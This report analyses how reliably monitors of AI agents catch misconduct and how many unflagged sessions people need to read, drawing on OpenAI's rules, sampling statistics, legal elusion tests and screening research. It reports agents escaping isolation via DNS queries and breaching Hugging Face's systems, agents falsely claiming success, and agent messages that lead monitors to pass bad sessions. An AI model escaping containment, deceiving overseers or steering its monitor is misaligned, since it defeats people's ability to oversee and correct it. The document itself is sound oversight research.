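The process has worked in at least one real case. In September, a model in training used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to get out of an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI reported that its monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused RL training of its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation.

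OpenAI also replayed the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. This is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and already knew what the agents had done.

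But the pause rule applies only after an alert, so it doesn't cover activity that the monitor wrongly passes. Suppose agents breach a critical boundary ten times and the monitor flags seven. Even if the three teams respond perfectly to those alerts, the other three breaches continue, and the August rule doesn't require anyone to look for them.

OpenAI's later changes have also sped up the response. In November, it introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a job stops producing output within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an instruction to stop it. If Control Room becomes unavailable, all requests to run the research models are denied. This is similar to the shutdown rule at the Brunswick nuclear plant, and it prevents work from continuing unnoticed after a safety system fails. However, a monitor that is running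 normally but misses a breach will not send the instruction to stop.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would meet the standard of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexities that make an equally rigorous argument difficult.

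The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They call for manual review of training data, but not of agents' sessions. Anthropic keeps some high-risk training environments paused until staff have reviewed them, but this review doesn't cover agents' sessions either. Reviewers who find a loophole in an environment can stop a model from learning to exploit it, but they will not find out how often a monitor misses misconduct.

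OpenAI's review process is demanding on paper. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk. The people training the model must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case.

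The dissent report would be a good place to challenge claims about the monitor. The guidelines ask for monitoring with high recall, or a low miss rate, but 卜 describes this as a requirement to catch known types of misalignment. A monitor could meet it and still miss kinds of misconduct that nobody has investigated. The dissenting author could ask how many unflagged sessions people had read and what they had found. If they had read none, the safety case would depend on an untested assumption about the monitor.

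According to Raj, by November OpenAI required researchers to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. This requirement makes it harder to start a job that nobody has assessed, which is a real improvement after July. It does not settle how strong the evidence in each case has to be, especially since OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases.

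### A random sample for an unproven monitor

The 5% sample is part of a system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026. The system uses little computing power on most activity and more on suspicious cases.

| Stage | What it examines | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's activations | Flagging as many possible problems as they can, even at the cost of false alarms |
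| AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations |
| Investigating agents | The agent's full history, with the option of running code | Finding cases that need intervention or further study |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other records | Deciding whether to alert a person |

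The AI reviewer normally receives only what the probes have flagged. OpenAI also sends it a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag, because the company is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier RL runs and internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, go straight to the AI reviewer.

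This is the only one of these laws and company rules in which doubt about a monitor leads to extra checks on what it passed. It resembles the US rule that a second person must review at least 10% of negative cervical smears.

As with rescreened smears, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the second reader. If the AI reviewer recognises only three in five of the bad exchanges in its sample, OpenAI will count about 60 misses for every 100 that the probes made. The probes and the reviewer use different information, so they may not often make the same mistakes, but only a comparison with another source of evidence could establish this.

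The invented organisation would need about five full-time staff to read 5% of its unflagged sessions. An AI reviewer can cover the same sample far more cheaply, but it would also miss some problems, and people would have to check some of its decisions to measure how often.

### Making progress depend on monitoring

OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it relies more heavily on monitoring and isolation during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned. The company evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage.

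Twelve days later, OpenAI proposed a similar condition for the whole industry. Its plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

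The proposal includes no pass mark for monitorability, and OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. The thresholds would also be difficult to set. OpenAI favours basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own. A common measure of monitorability would probably be even harder to agree on, because a miss rate depends on the monitor, the agent and the test cases chosen.

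Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said it made independently of any security incidents. The delay may give its safety staff more time, but it does not commit the company to any level of manual checking.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a dangerous capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It would make sense for a company to treat monitors the same way, assuming a high miss rate until it has evidence to the contrary and keeping people reading unflagged sessions in the meantime. The framework lists human review among its tools for monitoring models after launch, but doesn't specify how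 much review there should be.

The framework also gives OpenAI a way to recognise when evidence about a monitor is out of date. When the company accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. A change of agent or monitor would be an obvious condition to include, as would signs that a model can evade monitoring. The framework already uses such signs to separate its tiers of loss-of-control risk, although OpenAI describes most of those tiers as exploratory.

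Under the November proposal, a developer that could not monitor its next model well enough would have to stop before the threshold, instead of adding manual checks. Many organisations already have agents at work, and nobody has measured what their monitors miss. They could restrict those agents or have people read some of the unflagged sessions, but none of these laws or company rules specifies how many sessions to read.

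## How should manual checks be scheduled, and when may they be reduced?

The number of unflagged sessions people should read depends on what the organisation wants to learn. A few hundred random checks a month can reveal that a monitor misses nearly everything. Showing that it misses very little can take tens of thousands of checks when bad sessions are rare, so most organisations will also need other evidence.

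### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a share p of the unflagged sessions is bad, and staff check n of them at random. Each check turns up a harmless session with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If staff find no bad session in n random checks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the sessions are bad.

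In the invented organisation, staff confirmed 50 of the month's flagged sessions as bad and read none of the 99,000 unflagged ones. Suppose they now check 600 of the unflagged sessions at random, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes each, and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the rate of bad sessions among the unflagged ones is below 3/600, or 0.5%. But 0.5% of 99,000 is 495, so the monitor could still have missed up to 495 bad sessions while catching 50, which would be a miss rate of 495 ÷ 545, or 91%.

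The 600 checks are still worth doing, because a small sample can show that a monitor is poor much more easily than it can show that a monitor is good. If the monitor had missed 950 bad sessions, the worst case considered earlier, the sample would almost certainly have contained at least one of them. If it had missed 50, the chance would have been only 26%. Finding even one bad session would be strong evidence against the monitor, because 600 checks would find one only 3% of the time if the monitor had missed just five.

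To show a miss rate of at most 10%, staff would have to rule out six or more missed sessions, because with 50 catches, five misses give a rate of 9.1% and six give 10.7%. If staff check n of the 99,000 sessions, each missed session has a 1 − n/99,000 chance of going unchecked. The chance that six missed sessions all go unchecked is about (1 − n/99,000)⁶, which must be at most 0.05. The sixth root of 0.05 is 0.607, so staff would have to check 39.3% of the sessions, or about 39,000. This would take about 39 full-time staff for the month, and they would have to find no missed sessions.

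A good monitor would probably fail this test. If it had missed only two sessions, a miss rate of 4%, the 39,000 checks would have a 63% chance of including at least one of those two.

Spreading the checks over a longer period reduces the number needed each month. In a year at the same rates, staff would confirm 600 bad sessions, and the monitor could miss 66 before its miss rate passed 10%. Ruling out 67 or more misses would take about 52,000 clean checks, or about 4,300 a month. This assumes that the agent and the monitor stay the same all year, but few organisations will go that long without changing either.

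These calculations also require a sample from all agent activity. If staff draw sessions from the monitor's queue, they will miss any that the monitor didn't receive, such as the evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### What lawyers learned from sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must find the relevant documents in a huge collection for a court case. They often use a classifier to set aside documents that are probably irrelevant, then read a random sample of those, which is called an elusion test. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, documentation for a document-review product, describes the elusion rate as the "error rate of the discard pile".

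In one version of the test, a legal team first sets the highest elusion rate it can accept and calculates the sample size from that. The classifier passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) points out that a clean sample limits how high the rate is likely to be but does not prove that it is zero.

The test can work well when relevant documents are common. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from the discard pile. The true elusion rate is probably between 0.06% and 0.81%, which means the classifier missed 60 to 810 documents. Since it had found about 4,000, it had caught between 83% and 99% of the total. The invented organisation has a pile of almost the same size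 but only 50 confirmed bad sessions, so the same sample result would mean its monitor had missed between 55% and 94% of bad sessions.

A low elusion rate can therefore be misleading on its own. If 50 of the 99,000 unflagged sessions were bad, the elusion rate would be only 0.05%, even though the monitor would have missed half of all bad sessions. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends a test that samples the whole collection, partly because users need to know how common relevant documents are to interpret the elusion rate.

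Parties to lawsuits have argued over such figures. The law firm Sidley describes a dispute in which a sample of almost 2,400 discarded documents contained two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The special master, appointed by the court to handle disputes over documents, noted that this implied about 530 relevant documents among the 660,000 discarded. He treated the problems with the testing as a reason to order that more documents be produced. His figure was very uncertain, since two relevant documents in a sample of 2,400 are consistent with anything from about 70 to 2,000 missed documents.

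ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overstate how much a review has found. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged relevant or irrelevant. For AI monitors, this would mean having a second person recheck some of the flagged sessions. If 20 of the 50 confirmed sessions were harmless, the monitor caught only 30 bad ones, and five misses would make its miss rate 14% instead of 9%. If staff had wrongly dismissed some of the other 950 flags, the organisation would have missed problems that the monitor had correctly flagged.

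### Sampling some sessions more heavily

Staff can find more misses with the same number of checks by concentrating on the sessions most likely to contain them. Some monitors give each session a suspicion score, and an operator flags those that score above a threshold. Suppose 9,000 of the 99,000 unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold. Staff could make 450 of their 600 checks among those and the other 150 among the remaining 90,000.

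They must then reweight the results. Each bad session they find in the high-scoring group represents 20 sessions (9,000 ÷ 450), and each one in the low-scoring group represents 600 (90,000 ÷ 150). Two bad sessions in the first group and none in the second would give an estimate of 40 misses. Without reweighting, two bad sessions in 600 checks would give a mistaken estimate of 330.

Reweighting gives an estimate that is right on average as long as staff sample every group and choose sessions at random within each one. Whether staff find more misses depends on how well the monitor's score ranks the sessions it didn't flag. The table assumes 50 missed sessions and shows how many staff would find on average.

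| Where the 50 missed sessions are | 600 checks spread evenly | 450 high-scoring, 150 low-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 40 high-scoring, 10 low-scoring | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to the size of each group | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All low-scoring | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last row describes a monitor that confidently gives bad sessions low scores, for example because a message from the agent led it to treat something as agreed by the user. Heavier sampling of high scores would make such misses harder to find and weaken what staff can conclude if they find nothing. By the rule of three, 150 clean checks of the low-scoring group allow for up to 1,800 bad sessions there, compared with 495 in the whole pile after 600 evenly spread checks. There is evidence of this danger from breast screening. In the research behind the MASAI trial, fewer than half of the cancers that screening had missed were in the top-scoring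 group.

A score from a source other than the monitor may be more useful. Advani's simple detector beat AI judges at finding customer-service agents that falsely claimed success. Advani repeated the comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps for email, payments and shopping. A detector that used only the sequence of commands reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best AI judge reached 0.54, barely better than guessing. Advani recommends using such detectors to choose cases for closer attention. However, the AppWorld test contained only failed sessions, so it measured whether the detector could tell a false claim of success from an honest admission of failure. In real use, a detector would mostly have to tell false claims from true ones.

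Disagreement between models is another possible signal. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds with five independently built models. If few of the five agree with the tool, the radiologist knows to look more closely. In tests on nearly 3,000 scans, these warnings consistently helped when the tool had reported a bleed. When the tool had reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit. Unflagged agent sessions resemble this second case. But a false alarm does less harm if it only affects which sessions staff read that day, because they would have read the same number anyway.

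Staff can also choose which sessions to check by how much harm they could do. If 500 sessions a month can change live systems or move money, people could read all of them in about 83 hours. The organisation would then not need to estimate how many bad sessions the monitor misses in that group, although the readers could still miss some. It should report the results for this group separately, because they don't show how many bad sessions are missed among the other 99,500.

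### Seeded tests

A seeded test avoids the search for rare events because the organisation plants the bad sessions itself. If it plants 60 and the monitor catches 57, the catch rate is 95%. The Wilson score method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a percentage, puts the true rate between about 86% and 98%, so the monitor misses between about 2% and 14% of such cases. Checking 600 random sessions would give a much wider range, because few of them would be bad.

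Even so, catching 57 out of 60 seeds does not establish a miss rate below 10%. At the same 95% catch rate, the organisation would need about 140 seeds, with 133 caught, to bring the upper end of the interval just below 10%. Writing or adapting those seeds takes work, but much less than reading 39,000 sessions.

The interval is valid only for real cases that resemble the seeds. Suppose 60% of real bad sessions resemble the seeds, and the monitor catches 95% of those. The other 40% are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the monitor catches 20% of those. Overall it catches 65% (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2), so its true miss rate is 35%, well outside the interval. Planting more seeds of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

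Random checks and seeded tests work best together. When a random check finds a miss, staff can turn it into several new seeds by changing the tool, the wording and the task. They can also insert a harmful step into real harmless sessions, which keeps the untidiness of real work. The seeds should go through the monitor and every later filter. Staff should keep some seeds away from whoever adjusts the monitor, because otherwise the tests may measure only how well it has been tuned to them.

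### When to check

A person needs to check any irreversible action, such as a payment to a stranger or the deletion of the only copy of a file, before it happens. If 1,000 sessions a month each contain one such action and a proper check takes five minutes, these checks would take about 83 hours a month. The list of actions that require approval has to stay short, because people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without much thought.

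Organisations can shorten the list by making more actions reversible. An agent could move files to a holding area for a week instead of deleting them, or prepare a payment that goes out the next day. The delay helps only if someone checks the action before it ends or the problem comes to light in another way. If people review a random one in 167 sessions, the week will nearly always end before anyone has checked the session in which the files were moved.

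For everything else, staff can check later, and the schedule determines how long a fault continues before anyone sees it. Suppose staff read 20 random sessions a day and a new fault affects 1% of sessions. They will need to read 100 sessions on average to see one with the fault, which takes five days. The probability of not seeing one in k checks is 0.99ᵏ, which falls below 5% at 299 checks, so they have a 95% chance of seeing one within 15 days, but rarer faults take much longer.

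| Share of sessions with the fault | Average time until staff meet it | Time by which they meet it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 50 days | 150 days |
| 0.05% | 100 days | 300 days |

The invented organisation runs about 3,333 sessions a day, so a 1% fault affects about 33 of them. Over the average five days before staff read a faulty session, the fault affects about 167 sessions. A 0.1% fault affects only three or so a day but lasts ten times as long, so the average total is again about 167. This total depends only on the share of sessions that staff read. They read 20 of the 3,333 sessions each day, or one in 167. To keep the average down to 20 faulty sessions, they would have to read one in 20, which would take about five full-time staff.

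These are best-case figures because they assume that readers always recognise the fault in a faulty session. If they recognise it only half the time, the average delay doubles.

Spreading checks through the month is better than doing them all at the end. Reading 600 sessions on the last day of each month gives as much information about the monthly rate as reading 20 a day, but a fault that starts on the first of the month can do damage for four weeks before anyone checks.

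### Events that should trigger extra checks

Evidence about a monitor comes from a particular agent doing particular work, so it may not apply to other agents or work. Manufacturers have long dealt with the same limitation in "acceptance sampling", where buyers who cannot test every item inspect a sample from each batch and accept or refuse the whole batch according to how many defects they find. The main international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process. Inspectors apply it separately to each producer and process.

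By the same reasoning, a new version of an agent is a new production process, so its record should start again. The record should also start again when the monitor is new, even if the agent is the same.

| Event | Why earlier results may no longer hold | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| New agent version | It may misbehave in new ways or reveal less in its reasoning | Repeat the seeded tests with sessions from the new agent, and read many more random sessions in the first days |
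| New monitor, instructions or filters | The new version may miss what the old one caught | Run every old seed through the whole pipeline before the change |
| New tools or permissions | The agent can do things that no earlier session contained | Read most of the sessions that use them, at least at first |
| Shift in traffic | The monitor may be worse at the kind of work that has become more common | Sample that work separately |
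| Confirmed miss | The monitor has probably missed similar sessions | Search past sessions for the same pattern, add seeds based on it and increase random checks |

Extra checks are most valuable right after a change. If staff read 300 random sessions on the first day of a new agent version, they have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of sessions. Without the extra checks, it would take 15 days to reach the same chance. At ten minutes a session, reading all 300 takes 50 hours, or about a day's work for six people.

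A gradual release reduces the damage further. If the new version handles only 5% of traffic at first, it runs about 167 sessions a day. Staff who read 100 of those a day complete 300 checks in three days. In that time, a fault that occurs in 1% of sessions would affect about five sessions, compared with about 100 under a full release.

Shifts in traffic are harder to notice because nobody announces them. Staff can watch for changes in average session length, how often agents use each tool, and the share of sessions the monitor flags. A fall in flags deserves as much attention as a rise. The organisation should decide in advance how large a change triggers extra checks, because it is too easy to find a harmless explanation after the change has happened.

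Whether an organisation can estimate the total number of misses from a confirmed one depends on how it was found. If a customer complaint revealed it, the organisation cannot directly estimate how many others there are. If staff found it in a random sample of one in every 167 sessions, the best estimate is that the monitor missed about 167 such sessions in the period. A single discovery is a weak basis for an estimate, and the true figure could be a handful or several hundred. But it would be a mistake to record the miss as an isolated error, fix that one case and leave the number of checks unchanged.

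### Stepping down and back up

Acceptance sampling also has formal rules for changing how much people inspect. The ISO standard has three main levels (normal, tightened and reduced), and the switches between them depend on recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart on a quality-control website that gives no edition of the standard, sets out these thresholds:

| Current level | What happens | Next step |
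|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row | Tightened inspection |
| Normal | The "switching score", which builds up as batches pass, reaches 30 | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Five batches in a row pass | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | Stop the inspection scheme |

Reduced inspection is deliberately easier to lose than to gain. ISO describes the move to tightened inspection as automatic protection for the consumer, and the move to reduced inspection as an incentive that the "responsible authority" may choose to offer. An earlier edition of the standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 1999), says that refusing batches is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on suppliers to keep quality up. A team that runs AI agents would feel similar pressure if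 a confirmed miss meant more reading and slower releases.

Producers with a good record can move on to skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors let some whole batches through unseen. ISO (2005) limited this to suppliers with satisfactory quality assurance and effective controls. A US agricultural rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Description and qualification* allows inspectors to examine only half or a quarter of batches if all batches can be expected to be of essentially the same quality. CustomsMobile's *Flow diagram for skip lot sampling and inspection* adds that the choice must be strictly random, so inspectors may not take every fourth batch. An organisation should also choose agent sessions for checking strictly at random, both to keep its estimates valid and to prevent an agent from learning a pattern.

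The structure of these rules suits AI monitors better than the numbers in them do. ISO bases its plans on an "acceptance quality limit", the highest average percentage of defective items that the buyer considers acceptable. This works when defects are common enough to turn up in samples. Suppose the invented organisation treated each week as a batch, read 150 unflagged sessions a week and reduced its checks after five weeks in a row with no bad sessions found. A monitor that missed half of all bad sessions would leave about one bad session in every 2,000 unflagged ones. The checks would then have a 93% chance of finding no bad sessions in a given week and a 68% chance of finding none for five weeks in a row, so the organisation would probably reduce them.

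A better rule would state what the organisation must show and require enough evidence to show it. The following schedule is an example for work whose mistakes people can reverse. An unproven monitor starts at "Normal", much as a US inspection rule on FindLaw requires normal inspection unless the record allows less or calls for more.

| Level | Random checks of unflagged sessions | Staff time a week | Time to meet a 1% fault with 95% probability |
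|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 900 a week | 150 hours | 2 to 3 days |
| Normal | 300 a week | 50 hours | 7 days |
| Reduced | 75 a week | 12.5 hours | 28 days |

The organisation could be required to meet two conditions before moving from normal to reduced checking. First, staff must have made 3,000 random checks, which takes ten weeks, without finding a seriously bad session. This would put the upper confidence limit on the rate of such sessions at about one in 1,000. Second, the monitor must have caught at least 133 of 140 varied seeds over the same period. Both thresholds apply to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, as the FDA's do for glucose sensors.

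This standard is still modest, because a rate of one in 1,000 would allow 99 bad sessions a month among the 99,000, nearly twice as many as the monitor caught. The random checks mainly guard against large failures that nobody anticipated, while the claim that the miss rate is below 10% depends on the seeds. An organisation that cannot tolerate that many undetected bad sessions should not reduce its manual checks on this evidence.

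The organisation should also fix its review dates in advance and, at each review, count every check made since the previous review. If exactly one unflagged session in 1,000 is bad, a single set of 3,000 checks has a 5% chance of finding no bad sessions. But if the organisation keeps going and reduces checking as soon as any 3,000 checks in a row find none, it has about a 55% chance of getting such a run within a year.

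A monitor's average results can hide inconsistent performance. In *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman distinguish a document search's quality (how much relevant material it finds) from its reliability (how consistently it achieves an acceptable result). If the organisation plants 14 seeds a week, a monitor could catch all of them for nine weeks and only seven in the tenth. Its total of 133 out of 140 would meet the threshold, although the last week suggests that something has broken. Staff should look at each week's results before they approve a reduction in manual checks.

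Manual checks should increase without discussion when problems appear. One confirmed serious miss, a failed seeded test or any of the trigger events above would return the organisation to the normal level, and two serious misses within five weeks would move it to the tightened level. The ISO rules allow five failed batches at the tightened level before inspection stops. That is too lenient for agents that can do severe damage, and an organisation might reasonably pause or restrict the agents after the first serious miss at that level.

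Permission to make fewer checks should also have an expiry date, because some changes happen too slowly to set off a trigger. If it expires after six months, the organisation will have made only 1,950 checks at the reduced level. Even if all were clean, they would support an upper limit on the rate of only about one in 650. The organisation would have to make another 1,050 checks before the expiry date, or return to the normal level until it had enough.

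Many organisations will rarely reach the reduced level. If a record takes ten weeks to build and a new agent version arrives every ten weeks, the record has to be restarted just as it becomes useful. Organisations could keep an old version for longer, or move only stable, repetitive work to the reduced level. They could also rerun the seeded tests within days of an upgrade and require fewer random checks if the new version does similar work, though this assumes that the upgrade has not introduced a kind of failure absent from the seeds. Otherwise, they will have to keep spending the 50 hours a week for as long as their agents change so often.

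Someone also has to decide when checks may be reduced. The US skip-lot rule requires authorisation from a named official, the Administrator, and the procedure must be acceptable to both the user and the producer. In a company, the decision could belong to a named person who does not manage the team running the agents, since that team gains most from fewer checks. That person would record the threshold, the evidence and the expiry date before reducing checks. Increases would take effect without anyone's permission.

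## How well do people catch what a monitor misses?

People overlook many problems in plain view, especially rare ones, and they overlook more when an automated system has already passed the case. In one small study, experienced breast-screening readers found 71% of the cancers an AI system had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they could see the AI's output. Studies of people who oversee AI agents are fewer and give less precise figures, but they also show people confidently accepting faulty work.

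### Rare problems and wandering attention

Someone who checks random unflagged sessions may read hundreds or thousands of harmless ones before finding a bad one. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% when half of the images contained a target to 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner, or want stronger evidence before they report a target.

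Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

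Bad agent sessions may be much rarer than 1%. If the invented organisation's monitor has missed 50, only one unflagged session in 2,000 is bad. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Professional reviewers have more at stake than game players, so they may catch more than 27% of bad agent sessions this rare.

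Rarity may matter less when the target is obvious. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A reviewer would probably notice an agent that openly discusses an unauthorised attack, however rare such sessions are. Rarity is more worrying for subtle cases, such as an action that slightly exceeds what the user allowed.

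Filtering out the safest-looking cases has limited benefit because bad cases are still rare among the rest. Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of women in a screening programme have cancer, removing half of the cases from the radiologists' workload raises the rate among the rest to only 0.8%. Sampling suspicious sessions more heavily has the same limit. In the earlier example, 40 of the 50 missed sessions were among 9,000 high-scoring ones, so fewer than one in 200 high-scoring sessions was bad.

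Reviewers' attention can also lapse. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which either 10% or 50% of trials contained a target. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

It is less clear how quickly reviewers get worse over a long shift of reading sessions. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older experiments on vigilance used brief signals, while a medical image stays on screen until the reader moves on. A session's record also stays on screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can go back, but only if they notice. An organisation could measure the decline by planting known bad sessions throughout the day and comparing the share that reviewers catch in their first and last hours.

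### Seeing the machine's verdict first

Automation bias can make experts abandon judgements they would otherwise get right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

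| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not transfer directly to other settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI in the study was simulated, so radiologists were responding to supposed AI advice and not to a real tool. A wrong rating is also not necessarily a missed cancer, because some of the wrong suggestions made the mammogram seem more suspicious than it was.

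The comparison at the start of this section more closely resembles a monitor failing to flag a session. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from England's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The AI missed 14 cancers, and the readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked around these images slightly less when using the AI.

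The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. When using the AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want developers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since human readers may dismiss false alarms. This is also a reason to make AI monitors sensitive, although each extra flag takes time. Readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

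This was a small pilot study, and every reader worked without AI first, so the order could have affected the results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, however, radiologists who read 150 mammography examinations were better overall at telling cancers from healthy cases when they had AI support. A better average can still hide worse performance on the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the cases an organisation hopes to find by checking unflagged sessions.

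### People who oversee AI agents

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces is only just beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most earlier work was conceptual or used artificial tasks.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that caused a visible failure, or had a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many who missed them were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, while others saw evidence of the defect but misread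 it.

People may become less careful when an AI performs well. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or thought little was at stake. Checking less can be a sensible use of time, but some realised they had checked too little only after something went visibly wrong.

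People can still miss an agent's mistakes when they read a record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, participants used the agent to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed this, but the cart contained two.

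Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. In Advani's study of customer-service agents, AI judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. A plausible account can therefore mislead both a monitor and the person checking it.

The participants in both studies were users checking work they had requested, not trained reviewers looking for misconduct in other people's sessions. Trained reviewers might be more suspicious, but they also know less about what the user wanted. Neither study gives a figure an organisation could use as its own reviewers' recognition rate.

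Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate their work get less practice at it, so they become less able to judge whether an agent has done it well. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept. The warning is plausible, but it rests largely on research into other kinds of automation and does not establish how quickly people who review agent sessions lose their skills.

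### Correcting a sampling result for missed problems

The rule of three holds only if the reviewer recognises every bad session they read. If a share p of the unflagged sessions is bad and the reviewer recognises a share s of the bad sessions they read, each random check reveals a bad session with probability p × s. After n checks that find nothing, the organisation can be 95% confident only that p × s is below about 3/n, so the upper limit on p is about 3/(n × s).

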